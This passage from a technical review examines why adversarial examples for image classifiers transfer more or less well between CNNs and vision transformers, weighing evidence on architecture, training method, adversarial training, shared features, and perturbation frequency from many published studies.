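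An Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial examples from several networks misclassified fewer of the Inception-v3 examples than ViT-B/16 did under all seven attacks. Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2 are both CNNs, so a lower transfer rate to a ViT than to ordinary CNNs does not by itself indicate that architecture is the cause.

Later studies give mixed support to the first results for BiT-M-R50x1 and ViT-L-16, which suggest that examples from ViTs are generally better at fooling CNNs than examples from CNNs are at fooling ViTs. With a momentum attack, examples that Wei and colleagues made on ViT-B/16 fooled four CNNs 35.6 per cent of the time on average, while Zhang and colleagues got 20.4 per cent from Inception-v3 to ViT-B/16 with a variant of the same attack. With the best attack in each study, the rates were 52.3 per cent from ViT-B/16 and 56.7 per cent to it. The studies used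 different image sets and attacks, so differences of a few points mean little, but the second comparison shows no large asymmetry.

Mahmood and colleagues found that the direction in which adversarial examples transferred better differed between datasets. On CIFAR-10, examples made on ViT-B-16 fooled ResNet-56 more often than the reverse (13.9 against 9.0 per cent), but on CIFAR-100 they did so less often (9.0 against 22.2 per cent).

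Where the asymmetry appears, something other than shared features has to explain it. Some networks may be easier to fool than others, whichever model the examples come from. On ImageNet, examples transferred more easily from ViT-B-16 to ResNet-50 and BiT-M-R50x1 than in the reverse direction, and more easily from ResNet-50 to BiT-M-R50x1 than the reverse. A single ranking would account for this, with BiT-M-R50x1 the easiest to fool, then ResNet-50, then ViT-B-16.

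Mahmood and colleagues also plotted how each network labelled one picture per dataset as they added more noise. The ResNets soon made mistakes on random noise, while the ViTs mostly tolerated it. That fits the ranking, but one picture per dataset is weak evidence, and the ResNets were also more sensitive in the CIFAR-100 plot, where the ranking of transfer rates was reversed. A rival explanation is that perturbations from the two families differ in how fine their patterns are. Testing this would require experiments that separate fine detail from coarse.

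### Transfer within a family

Low transfer between families is more informative if transfer within each family is high. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) measured transfer among three ViTs and among four CNNs on medical images, namely microscope slides, skin photographs, retinal scans and chest X-rays. Adversarial examples transferred between different ViTs 91.1 to 93.4 per cent of the time and between different CNNs 72 to 82.4 per cent of the time. The paper interprets this as a sign that attention-based networks tend to develop similar weaknesses, whereas CNNs learn more varied features. It did not test transfer between ViTs and CNNs.

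These figures may overstate transfer. The researchers took networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs and used them on the medical images without further training. They counted an attack as successful if the network's label was wrong afterwards, so an image the network had already misclassified could count as a success. This is a serious worry because the perturbation budget made little difference. As ε rose sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255, the average transfer rate stayed between 75.5 and 79.0 per cent among CNNs and between 91.4 and 92.8 per cent among ViTs. If the perturbations were causing most of the mistakes, one would expect much larger ones to cause noticeably more.

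If shared features drive transfer, attacks should also transfer better between more similar networks within a family. *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested this on a large number of CNNs, using centred kernel alignment (CKA) to measure similarity. To compute CKA, one passes the same images through two networks and, for one layer in each, makes a table of how similar the layer's responses are for every pair of images. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, and a score of 1 means a perfect match. Rotating a network's internal representation leaves its table unchanged and so does not affect CKA. As the theory showed, such rotations also have no effect on attacks on pixels.

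The CNNs were moderately similar, with an average score of 0.45. The most similar pair, at 0.57, was two small networks designed for mobile devices, and the least similar, at 0.32, was a simple 11-layer network and a densely connected one with 201 layers. Early layers were the most similar. A decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its inputs, predicted transfer with over 90 per cent accuracy for the attacks that do not use the source's gradient and for the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. Klause and Bunzel note that the results varied between subsets of the data and may not generalise.

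This is weak support for the feature account. The prediction worked for only some attacks, and high accuracy is easy to reach if the rates hardly vary. An attack that stops at the smallest successful perturbation should rarely transfer, so always predicting a low rate would be accurate. The scores also covered a narrow range and came only from CNNs, so we can't use them to judge whether a CNN and a ViT are dissimilar enough to explain the transfer rates between them.

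### What counts as poor transfer

The cross-family ImageNet results in this section all use perturbation budgets of about 16/255. In the linear example from the theory, halving the budget doubles the gradient alignment an attack needs, so attacks that transfer between two networks at 16/255 may rarely transfer at 8/255. Mahmood and colleagues used the smaller budget for CIFAR and the larger one for ImageNet, so differences between their results on the two datasets may partly reflect the budget rather than the kind of image.

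The choice of images can matter as much. Zhang and colleagues divided the number of successes by the total number of adversarial examples, including any made from images that the target already got wrong. Suppose a target misclassifies 20 per cent of the unaltered images and the attack fools it on a quarter of the rest. Mahmood and colleagues' formula gives a transfer rate of 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' method gives 40 per cent if the target stays wrong about the images it already misclassified. Wei and colleagues used only images that all their networks classified correctly. These images are probably easier and lie further from the decision boundaries, which would lower the rates.

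All these rates are also for untargeted attacks. Targeted rates may be much lower. If an adversarial example makes Inception-v3 label a photograph "gibbon" and ViT-B/16 label it "teapot", the untargeted rate counts this the same as if both had labeled it "gibbon". Agreement on a chosen wrong label would be better evidence that the perturbation had changed a feature that both networks use to identify the same class.

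## Separating architecture from training

A CNN and a ViT from a public collection usually differ in more than architecture. Their developers may have trained them on different images, for different lengths of time, and with different data augmentation. Any of these differences could change the features a network relies on. Transfer is low between BiT-M-R50x1 and ResNet-50, both CNNs, which suggests that a difference in training may be enough to lower it. To find out what architecture contributes, researchers have to change it while holding training fixed, or change the training of a single architecture and measure how far transfer falls.

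### A similarity score built from transfer

Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, compared 69 ImageNet classifiers. They chose only networks with 79 to 83 per cent accuracy, so that large differences in accuracy would not distort the results. They also left out networks with extra training data, unusual image sizes, or distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another's outputs. They then attacked each network on 5,000 images, using 50 steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

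For networks A and B, they took the images that both classified correctly and measured the transfer rate in each direction. If r is the average of the two rates in per cent, the similarity score is

similarity(A, B) = log r

where log is the natural logarithm, and a small constant replaces r if no example transfers. Two identical networks would score log 100, or about 4.6, if the attack always worked. Averaging the two directions means that the score can't show whether examples transfer better one way than the other.

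To see how much training matters, Hwang and colleagues also compared differently trained versions of one CNN (ResNet-50) and one small transformer (ViT-S). The percentages in the table are their average scores converted back into transfer rates.

| What differs between the two networks | ResNet-50 | ViT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting point | 4.23 (69%) | 4.21 (67%) |
| Settings such as the learning rate | 4.05 (57%) | 4.22 (68%) |
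| Training regime | 3.27 (26%) | 3.44 (31%) |

The average score across all pairs of the 69 architectures was 2.73, or about 15 per cent. Hwang and colleagues concluded that new architectures make networks more diverse than new training regimes do.

These percentages are geometric means, because the researchers averaged the logarithms of the transfer rates. Rates of 5 and 45 per cent, for example, have a geometric mean of 15 per cent but an ordinary mean of 25. The more the rates vary, the further the geometric mean falls below the ordinary one. Rates probably vary more among 69 architectures than among copies of one network, so the gap between 26 and 15 per cent might be smaller with ordinary means.

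A bigger problem is that the 69 networks also differ in training. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison includes different starting points and settings, and some differences in training regime, which they consider necessary for each architecture to perform well. The 15 per cent therefore reflects both architecture and training. A new training regime alone cut the rate for ResNet-50 from 69 to 26 per cent, so much of the apparent effect of architecture could come from training.

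However, the training regimes for the single architectures probably varied more than those of the 69 networks. Two of the 22 ResNet-50s had learned partly from about a billion unlabelled images, which would have excluded them from the main comparison. Some of the others came from a library whose versions probably change the input layer, as the 101-layer version in the main comparison does. Both facts would make the training effect look larger than it is. The fairest test would be to train all 69 architectures with one recipe, but a recipe that suits a CNN may work badly for a ViT.

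The same researchers also found differences between architectures without using attacks. They averaged the outputs of two networks, for all 2,346 possible pairs, and measured how much this reduced the error rate on ordinary photographs. Pairs with lower similarity scores tended to improve more, with a correlation of −0.32. Combining different architectures also helped more than combining ResNet-50s or ViT-Ss from different training regimes. Averaging reduces errors only if the networks make different mistakes, so these results give some independent support to the premise that architectures rely on different features. But the correlation accounts for only about a tenth of the variation, and the networks in these pairs again differed in training too.

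### Which parts of an architecture matter

"Architecture" covers many design choices, and a CNN and a ViT usually differ in several of them. Hwang and colleagues described each network by 13 components, including its base architecture, input layer and activation function. They fitted a statistical model to predict how similar two networks are from the components in which they differ, then shuffled one component at a time and measured how much the predictions changed.

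Base architecture (CNN, transformer or another general type) mattered most. The design of the input layer and the size of the input image mattered about as much as basic components such as normalisation, activation functions and attention. Depthwise convolution, which filters each channel separately to reduce computation, made little difference.

This ranking is somewhat uncertain because the components tend to occur together. All ten networks that the researchers classed as plain transformers use the same kind of normalisation and the same activation function, whereas only one of the plain CNNs, ConvNeXt-T, uses that normalisation by itself. A statistical model can't easily separate the effects of components that nearly always change together. The list of components also left out the training recipe. If transformers tend to have different recipes from CNNs, the model's estimate for the base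 architecture would include the effect of the recipe.

Hwang and colleagues also sorted the networks into ten groups according to their similarity scores. The groups follow the division between CNNs and transformers only roughly:

- ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are in a group of twelve CNNs, most of them close relatives of the ResNets.
- ViT-S shares a group with other transformers, but also with two networks that use neither convolution nor attention. Nearly all of these networks start by cutting the image into 16-by-16 patches.
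- ConvNeXt-T is a CNN, but it is in a group with Swin-T and several other transformers. Like Swin-T, it starts by cutting the image into 4-by-4 patches.
- A ViT with 32-by-32 patches is in a group consisting mostly of CNNs.

The input layer plausibly affects transfer because it is the first step in turning pixels into features. If two networks differ mainly in that layer, the architectural difference could reduce transfer even though both rely on the same features.

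The groupings probably don't depend much on the choice of attack. When Hwang and colleagues recomputed the scores for eight of the networks with AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks, the new scores correlated at 0.98 with the old ones. Attacks designed to transfer well gave similar results. A better attack can raise the transfer rates without changing which networks are most alike.

### Different ways of learning

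Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that how a network learns influences transfer much more than its architecture does. This is nearly the opposite of what Hwang and colleagues concluded.

Most image classifiers are trained by supervised learning, on labelled images. Li and colleagues compared this with three ways of learning without labels. In contrastive learning, a network learns to represent two distorted versions of the same picture similarly. In masked image modelling, it learns to fill in hidden patches, and in diffusion it learns to remove noise. To turn these networks into classifiers, the researchers added a linear classifier that predicts the label from the network's internal representation. Using CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, they then made adversarial examples on each network and tested them on the others.

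Adversarial examples transferred well between three supervised networks, a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-v3. They transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even with the same architecture. According to the paper, the supervised and contrastive networks were both ResNet-50s, but its table of training settings lists the contrastive one as a smaller ResNet-18. The other two comparisons also changed the architecture, since the masked-image network was a small ViT and the diffusion network was a U-Net, which outputs an image.

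Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in the features that each training method learns. They built training images that contained only the non-robust features of a contrastive network, and trained new networks on them. A new contrastive network reached 60.0 per cent accuracy, but a supervised network reached only 18.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. The contrastive network's non-robust features were therefore of little use to a supervised learner. This is similar to the argument about architectures, except that the difference in features comes from the training method.

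The attack's objective also matters. Examples designed to raise the loss used in contrastive learning lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5 to 70.3 per cent. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's representation of the image away from the original, lowered it to 33.2 per cent. An attack on the ordinary classification loss of a supervised network left accuracy below 1 per cent. The researchers say the distinction between ways of learning is not absolute. Part of the poor transfer comes from attacks aimed at the wrong objective, although the comparison between whole networks avoided this by using the classification loss throughout.

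Both studies can be right, because they compared different things. The supervised networks of Li and colleagues were all CNNs, so good transfer between them is weak evidence of how well examples transfer from a CNN to a ViT. But their training differences were much larger than a new set of image distortions. Hwang and colleagues included transformers and many other designs, but most of their training regimes used labels. Three of their seven ViT-S regimes were self-supervised, meaning that the network first learned without labels. Only 12 of the 21 pairs therefore combined a self-supervised regime with one of the others, and the rates for those pairs could be much lower than the average of 31 per cent.

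Whether architecture or training matters more depends on which networks someone compares, so the question is not very meaningful in general. For example, replacing a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-101 changes the architecture only slightly, while replacing labels with a denoising task changes the training a lot. Transfer between a typical CNN and a typical ViT may be low because of differences in both architecture and training.

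### Changing only the source's training

If architecture prevented a CNN's adversarial examples from transferring to a ViT, retraining the CNN would not help much. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested this in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* with ResNet-50s trained to resist adversarial examples to different degrees. They ran targeted attacks on 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and 300 steps per image, and counted how often the target model gave the chosen wrong label.

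The numbers at the top of the table give the overall length of the perturbations used in training, with 0 for a standard network.

| Target | Source trained at 0 | Source trained at 0.1 | Source trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 v2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

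CLIP is a transformer that learned to match pictures with their captions, so it differed from the source in both architecture and learning task.

A perturbation of length 0.1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes each value by about a fifteenth of the smallest step in an 8-bit image. Training the source model on perturbations this small still raised targeted transfer to the ViT more than eightfold, with the same source architecture, target and attack budget. The two architectures therefore do not limit transfer to the 3.9 per cent measured with the standard ResNet-50.

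Architecture may still matter, since the ViT remained harder to fool than any of the CNNs. With the source trained at 0.1, the hardest CNN to fool was a MobileNetV2, at 52.5 per cent. But similarity of design is not a reliable guide to transfer between CNNs. The standard source did badly against ResNet-50 v2, a revised version of its own design, and very well against DenseNet-121.

Springer and colleagues proposed that slightly robust networks rely on features that overlap with those of every standard network they tested. To test this, they altered one image until the source network represented it almost the same way as a second image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the target network's activations for the two images in the layer before the class scores. For the ViT, the similarity averaged 0.07 when the source was a standard ResNet-50, 0.21 for moderately robust sources,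 and 0.09 for the most robust one. For VGG-16, the corresponding averages were 0.33, 0.53, and 0.33.

The decline at the end fits their explanation. A little adversarial training could make a network drop fragile features that few other networks share, while too much could make it drop features that standard networks still need. Alternatively, adversarial training may make the source's loss smoother, so that an attack is less likely to end up at a peak that exists only in the source, the problem Demontis and colleagues described. The test with pairs of images does not rule this out, because it also depends on an attack that follows the source's gradients.

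The cosines are also only comparable within a single target model. CLIP's average cosine was 0.53 even with the standard source model, whose targeted attacks almost never worked on it. CLIP probably gives fairly similar representations to most photographs, so a high cosine on CLIP doesn't necessarily mean that many features transferred.

### When both networks are adversarially trained

Springer and colleagues used one source architecture. *Defense That Attacks* uses four small sources (three CNNs and a ViT) and eight larger targets (seven CNNs and a ViT), each in a standard and an adversarially trained version. The researchers computed untargeted adversarial examples with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and reported the targets' accuracy on them, so lower accuracy means better transfer.

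Because the adversarially trained targets were less accurate before the attack, the last column gives the share of the original accuracy that the attack removed, calculated from the averages over the eight targets.

| Source → target | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard → standard | 78.3% | 32.88% | 58% |
| Standard → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 48.09% | 25% |
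| Adversarially trained → standard | 78.3% | 26.58% | 66% |
| Adversarially trained → adversarially trained | 64.3% | 13.16% | 80% |

Adversarially trained networks resisted examples from standard networks well but were very vulnerable to examples from one another. This suggests that adversarial training gives networks something in common, as the feature account would predict. A general difference in how easy targets are to fool does not easily explain the result, because the same targets were the hardest to fool with examples from standard networks and the easiest to fool with examples from adversarially trained ones.

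Adversarially training the source CNNs improved transfer to the standard ViT-B/16 almost as much as switching to a source from the target's own family. The ViT-B/16 kept an average accuracy of 52.4 per cent on adversarial examples from the three standard CNNs. Its average accuracy was 34.7 per cent on examples from adversarially trained versions of those CNNs, and its accuracy was 33.9 per cent on examples from the standard small ViT.

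Adversarial examples transferred well between all the adversarially trained networks, but still better within a family than across families. Examples made on CNNs reduced the accuracy of other CNNs to 9.0 per cent and that of the ViT to 19.3 per cent. Examples made on the small ViT reduced the accuracy of the larger ViT to 6.9 per cent and that of the CNNs to 23.8 per cent.

Even this gap may be partly due to training. The CNNs and ViTs were trained with different optimisation methods, and the CNNs were trained until their performance on clean images stopped improving, while the ViTs were trained for 300 passes through the data. The size of the attack also matters. For the adversarially trained networks, the training perturbations were 2/255, an eighth of the size used to attack them. Hwang and colleagues compared five adversarially trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 and found an average similarity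 of only 3.15, or about 23 per cent. High transfer between robust networks is therefore not a general rule and may require perturbations much larger than those used in training.

*Defense That Attacks* explains its results using saliency maps made with integrated gradients. This method adds up a network's gradients as an image brightens in steps from black to normal, then multiplies the sum by the pixel values. For a picture of an ostrich, the map of an adversarially trained DenseNet-121 highlights the head, body and legs, while the standard version's map is scattered over the feathers' texture and parts of the background. The researchers infer that adversarially trained networks rely on meaningful parts of objects, which other networks also use, so perturbations of those parts transfer.

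That may be true, but a few pictures are weak evidence for it. The researchers described the maps without measuring how much they overlapped, and did not test whether pairs of networks with more similar maps had higher transfer rates. The maps also show locations in an image rather than features. The attack in these experiments follows integrated gradients at every step, so a cleaner map could accompany a more transferable attack because the same gradients produce both, regardless of which features the network relies on.

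### Sixty deepfake detectors

A better way to separate the causes is to pair every architecture with every kind of training. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) did this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, using networks that judge whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. They used three CNNs and three transformers as backbones, the main networks inside the detectors. Combining these six backbones with two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five sets of manipulated faces gave 60 detectors.

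The researchers altered 2,000 manipulated images, within a perturbation budget of 8/255, to make detectors accept them as real. They used AutoAttack and a second attack that averages its gradient over small random rotations, shifts, resizing and noise. Both attacks fooled their source detectors more than 99 per cent of the time, so failure on the source does not explain the low transfer.

To isolate one factor, they compared pairs of detectors that shared it with pairs that did not, while keeping the other characteristics of source and target the same. For architecture family, they left out pairs with the same backbone because including them would have made the family effect look larger. The table gives the rise in transfer rate in percentage points.

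| What source and target share | AutoAttack | Attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| The same backbone | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Set of manipulated faces | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Only the architecture family | 3.7 | 7.1 |

All these effects are statistically significant, but sharing a family helped much less than sharing a backbone. ResNet34 and EfficientNet-B4 are both CNNs, yet this raised transfer by only a few percentage points. That is a problem for the argument about architectures if it depends on "CNN features" and "ViT features" being two distinct sets. Still, average transfer was only 7.2 per cent with AutoAttack and 19.5 per cent with the other attack, so even a few points are a noticeable increase.

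The backbone effect may not be purely architectural either. In 40 of the 90 matched comparisons used to measure it, the source and target also had the same kind of pretraining. Two detectors with the same backbone and pretraining probably started from the same weights, some of which may have changed little afterwards. The effect of pretraining is easier to interpret because in 750 of its 870 comparisons, the source and target had different backbones and so could not have shared their initial weights. They shared the data and task used in pretraining.

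The ranking of the factors also changed with the attack. A shared backbone mattered most with AutoAttack, but pretraining and training data mattered more with random transformations. Mamede and colleagues suggest that the two attacks exploit different kinds of similarity between detectors. This fits Naseer and colleagues' finding that random resizing narrowed the gap between CNNs and transformers. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, found that similarity scores were stable across attacks, but their check involved only eight networks and did not estimate the effects of training separately.

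These numbers may not apply directly to ImageNet classifiers. The detectors make a single yes-or-no decision and may rely on faint traces of the software that manipulated the face. They also recognised the kind of manipulation they had trained on much better than a mixture of kinds. The researchers trained each combination only once, so they could not measure how much the results varied between random starting points.

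The models also shared a good deal of vulnerability despite low average transfer. Mamede and colleagues considered an attacker who could try examples from many sources and both attacks on each image, but only from sources with a different backbone and without the target's full set of manipulated training images. At least one example succeeded for 64.5 per cent of the images on average. This is an upper bound for such an attacker, since many attempts give many chances of success. Still, different backbones and training data did not protect most of the images from every perturbation, even though a perturbation from any one source usually failed.

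## Experiments that isolate the features

Comparing whole networks, such as the sixty deepfake detectors, can show that transfer varies with design and training, but not which features are responsible. Researchers can test features more directly by planting one in the data, or by testing whether one network can learn from the patterns that fool another.

### A cue that only one model can use

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, added an artificial cue to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They first trained two models to tell ordinary 3s and 7s apart. One was linear and the other was quadratic, so it could also use the products of pairs of pixels. Both were over 98 per cent accurate, and more than 60 per cent of adversarial examples transferred between them.

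The researchers then gave each of two pixels at the centre of every image a positive or negative value. The signs were opposite in every 3 and the same in every 7, so the product of the two values is negative for a 3 and positive for a 7. A quadratic model can classify every image from that product alone.

A linear model can't use this cue. If the two pixels are a and b, then (a, b) is (1, −1) or (−1, 1) in a 3, and (1, 1) or (−1, −1) in a 7. When the two versions of each digit are equally common, each pixel averages zero in both classes, so no weighted sum of the two pixels can separate the classes.

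After training on the altered images, both models were still easy to fool. An ordinary gradient step fooled the linear model, and changing the sign of the product at the centre fooled the quadratic one. Tramèr and colleagues report that neither perturbation transferred, but they don't give a rate. They had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models at once.

This is the clearest support for premise 3, because the two kinds of model stayed the same and only the available cues changed. But the cue was extreme, because it was a perfect predictor that the linear model could not represent at all. A CNN and a ViT, by contrast, can both represent most of the patterns in a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any real dataset has this property.

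They also ran a converse test on the ordinary digits, with a perturbation that needed no source model. They shifted each image in the direction from its own class's average image to the other's. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 39 per cent for the linear model, from 99.3 to 51 for the quadratic model, from 99.3 to 43 for a fully connected network, and from 99.9 to 76 for a CNN. All four models seem to rely partly on the difference between the average images, but the CNN is the least sensitive to it.

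Transfer can be high even if two networks share only a few vulnerable directions. Using two CNNs trained on MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found about 15 orthogonal perturbations per image that each fooled the source network, but only about 2 of these also fooled the target. Yet a single gradient step transferred 68 per cent of the time. A high transfer rate is therefore weak evidence that two networks rely on mostly the same features.

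### Learning from another network's perturbations

Ordinary photographs contain no planted cue, so Ilyas and colleagues used training to test which patterns a network can pick up. In the version of the experiment relevant to transfer, they perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image until a standard ResNet-50 assigned it to the next class in the list, then labelled it with that class. Each perturbation had a length of at most 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, so the images look mislabelled to a person.

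The shifted labels make this a strict test, because a network that learned from the visible content would give every ordinary photograph the label of the next class and would almost never be right. A new network trained on these images labelled 43.7 per cent of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing, and gave the shifted label for only 16.2 per cent. When the researchers made the perturbations on an adversarially trained network instead, the new network gave the correct label for 5.8 per cent and the shifted label for 65.5 per cent. A new network can therefore favour the patterns that fool a standard network over the visible object.

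Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on these relabelled images and measured each one's accuracy on ordinary photographs. They also measured how often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of each architecture. The architectures with higher accuracy tended to be fooled more often. The relationship also held for targeted attacks, whose success is hard to explain by general fragility.

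This result supports the feature account of successful transfer. When attacks transfer well, the target's architecture is good at learning the source's non-robust features, and the researchers measured this learning on unaltered photographs. The result is weaker evidence about why transfer fails, because an architecture may learn poorly from faint patterns of any kind. Using several source networks would help to check this, since a general weakness should appear with every source. The result also comes from supervised learning, and Li and colleagues found that non-robust features are of little use across different ways of learning.

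### Perturbations that teach nothing

The same experiment can fail if someone builds the perturbations differently. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed examples that fool one particular network and almost no other. He trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 as the network to attack, and ten more ResNet-18s from different random starting points. The attack then minimised the sum

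L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

where f is the attacked network, t is the chosen wrong class, y is the correct class and the fᵢ are the ten other networks. The first term pushes f towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the others on the right one.

Nakkiran tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet-18 that was not used in the attack, and counted how often it predicted the target class. He also repeated the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. The table's last two columns give the accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled images, measured first against the correct labels and then against the shifted ones.

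| Attack and limit | Fooled the source | Transferred | Correct labels | Shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8/255 per value | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, 8/255 per value | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Standard, length 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, length 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fooled the source network almost as reliably as the standard ones, but a new network learned nothing useful from them and relied on the visible objects instead. He calls these examples bugs, meaning quirks of one trained network that don't correspond to any pattern in the data.

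In a reply published with the article, Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist. They pointed out that these examples fit the trend from the five architectures, since the perturbations models learned least from also transferred the least. This strengthens the link between transfer and learnable features, but it also makes it harder to infer from poor transfer that architectures rely on different features.

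The source and target networks in these tests had the same architecture and training data, yet transfer fell below 2 per cent because the perturbation contained almost nothing that any other network used. So a CNN's adversarial example could fail on a ViT for at least two reasons. The perturbation may have changed features that CNNs use and ViTs don't, or it may have exploited a quirk of that one CNN. Only the first would support the argument that the two architectures rely on different features.

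To test whether adversarial examples fail on a ViT because of its architecture, researchers can try them on a freshly trained network with the source's architecture. If the examples fail there too, their failure on the ViT is little evidence about architecture. The existing data partly pass this test. Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks from a standard ResNet-50 almost never worked on transformers, and took this to suggest that the features of standard CNNs and transformers are largely different. The same attacks worked well on a DenseNet-121, so they were not merely exploiting quirks of the source network. But they did badly on ResNet-50 v2, which suggests that much of what the perturbations changed was not common to CNNs in general.

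Nakkiran describes the gradient as having one component that adds features of the target class and another that is essentially random. An ordinary attack probably mixes both. The transfer rate would then depend partly on their proportions, which vary with the attack. This could explain why some attacks transfer much better than others between the same two networks.

Nakkiran also objects to the definition of a non-robust feature. He argues that for any robust feature, one can define a fragile one that matches it on all ordinary data, so every dataset has non-robust features by definition. To show that vulnerability can arise without any fragile pattern in the data, he trained a ResNet-18 to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel on this task, but changes of 0.01 flipped the trained network's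 prediction on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data but became fragile while fitting the wrong labels. This kind of fragility comes from overfitting, and different networks may overfit differently.

### Same mistake or different mistake

The target's wrong labels can provide more information than the transfer rate alone. *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) sorts examples that fooled the source into three groups according to the target's output. Suppose the source classifies a perturbed image of a cat as a dog. If the target still classifies it as a cat, the example has not transferred. If the target also classifies it as a dog, the paper calls this the same mistake, and if the target classifies it as something else, such as a frog, a different mistake.

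The experiments used CNNs on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of somewhat larger photographs, and both CNNs and fully connected networks on pictures of clothing. In most successful transfers, the second network gave the same wrong answer as the first. The rate of these shared mistakes rose with the overall transfer rate, with a correlation above 0.99. The feature account predicts this, because a perturbation that adds dog features should make other networks that use those features answer "dog".

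Different mistakes were less common but still occurred. On STL-10, a one-step targeted attack caused them on about 20 per cent of examples even when the two networks had the same architecture and initial weights. Larger perturbations increased the number of same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

Waseda and colleagues suggest that one perturbation can contain features of several wrong classes, which networks weight differently. The supplement to *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* gives an example with two linear classifiers that differ only in how they weight the same 1,000 weak features. Classifier A uses weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. If each feature has an average strength of 0.11 and random noise of size 1, both classifiers are over 99 per cent accurate.

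If an attacker reverses the first 500 features, A remains correct about 93 per cent of the time but B is correct only about 7 per cent of the time, because these features have small weights in A and large ones in B. The two classifiers use exactly the same features, and the cosine between their weight vectors is about 0.5. Transfer can therefore fail because models rely on the same features to different degrees.

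To test the idea on real networks, the researchers added the gradients of two attacks to build single perturbations that pushed two networks towards different classes. On CIFAR-10, these perturbations made a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 predict their separate target classes 95.4 per cent of the time. The researchers then made two training sets from the same perturbed images, one labelled with the ResNet-18's target class and the other with the VGG-16's. If the images contained features of both classes, new networks should learn something from either set of labels.

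| Perturbed images and labels | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, class chosen for ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| CIFAR-10, class chosen for VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| STL-10, class chosen for ResNet-18 | 24.0% | 25.4% |
| STL-10, class chosen for VGG-16 | 53.7% | 57.2% |

The percentages are accuracies on ordinary test images, where guessing would give 10 per cent. In seven of the eight cases the new network did much better than guessing, so one image can carry usable features of two wrong classes.

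The exception may reflect unstable training rather than a feature that a VGG-16 can learn and a ResNet-18 can't. The researchers repeated the experiment with two VGG-16s that had started from the same weights. A new ResNet-18 reached 63.5 per cent with the labels chosen for one of them and 11.0 per cent with those chosen for the other. Architecture can't explain that difference, because both models were VGG-16s.

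A small result on the clothing pictures is more relevant to architecture, because each new network did better with labels chosen for its own type. A fully connected network reached 75.4 per cent with labels chosen for a fully connected network and 62.1 per cent with labels chosen for a CNN. A CNN reached 82.9 per cent with the CNN labels and 80.3 per cent with the others. A general sensitivity to faint patterns would not produce this reversal, though the CNN's gap is too small to be strong evidence.

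The experiment shows that relying on different features can cause networks to make different mistakes, but not that it causes most naturally occurring ones. The researchers deliberately put two sets of features into each image, whereas an ordinary attack aims at one network. They also examined naturally occurring mistakes on aircraft photographs from 100 classes. When a one-step untargeted attack led a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 to different wrong answers, the two networks still tended to choose aircraft from the same manufacturer. In those cases, they probably responded to much the same features but drew the line between similar classes differently. None of these tests included a ViT, so applying the results to transfer between CNNs and ViTs is an extrapolation.

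### Coarse and fine patterns

The most specific proposal about CNNs and ViTs concerns the scale of the patterns they use. Any image can be split into low frequencies, the coarse patterns that change slowly across it, and high frequencies, the fine patterns that change from one pixel to the next. A filter can remove either kind.

Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Visual Transformers*, filtered adversarial perturbations to keep only the coarse or only the fine part, and found that ViTs were less sensitive than CNNs to the fine part. Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021), in *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks*, processed the whole adversarial image in ways that mainly remove fine detail. This did little to protect plain ViTs but helped hybrids that include convolutional layers. The perturbations that fool a plain ViT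 therefore seem to lie largely in coarser patterns.

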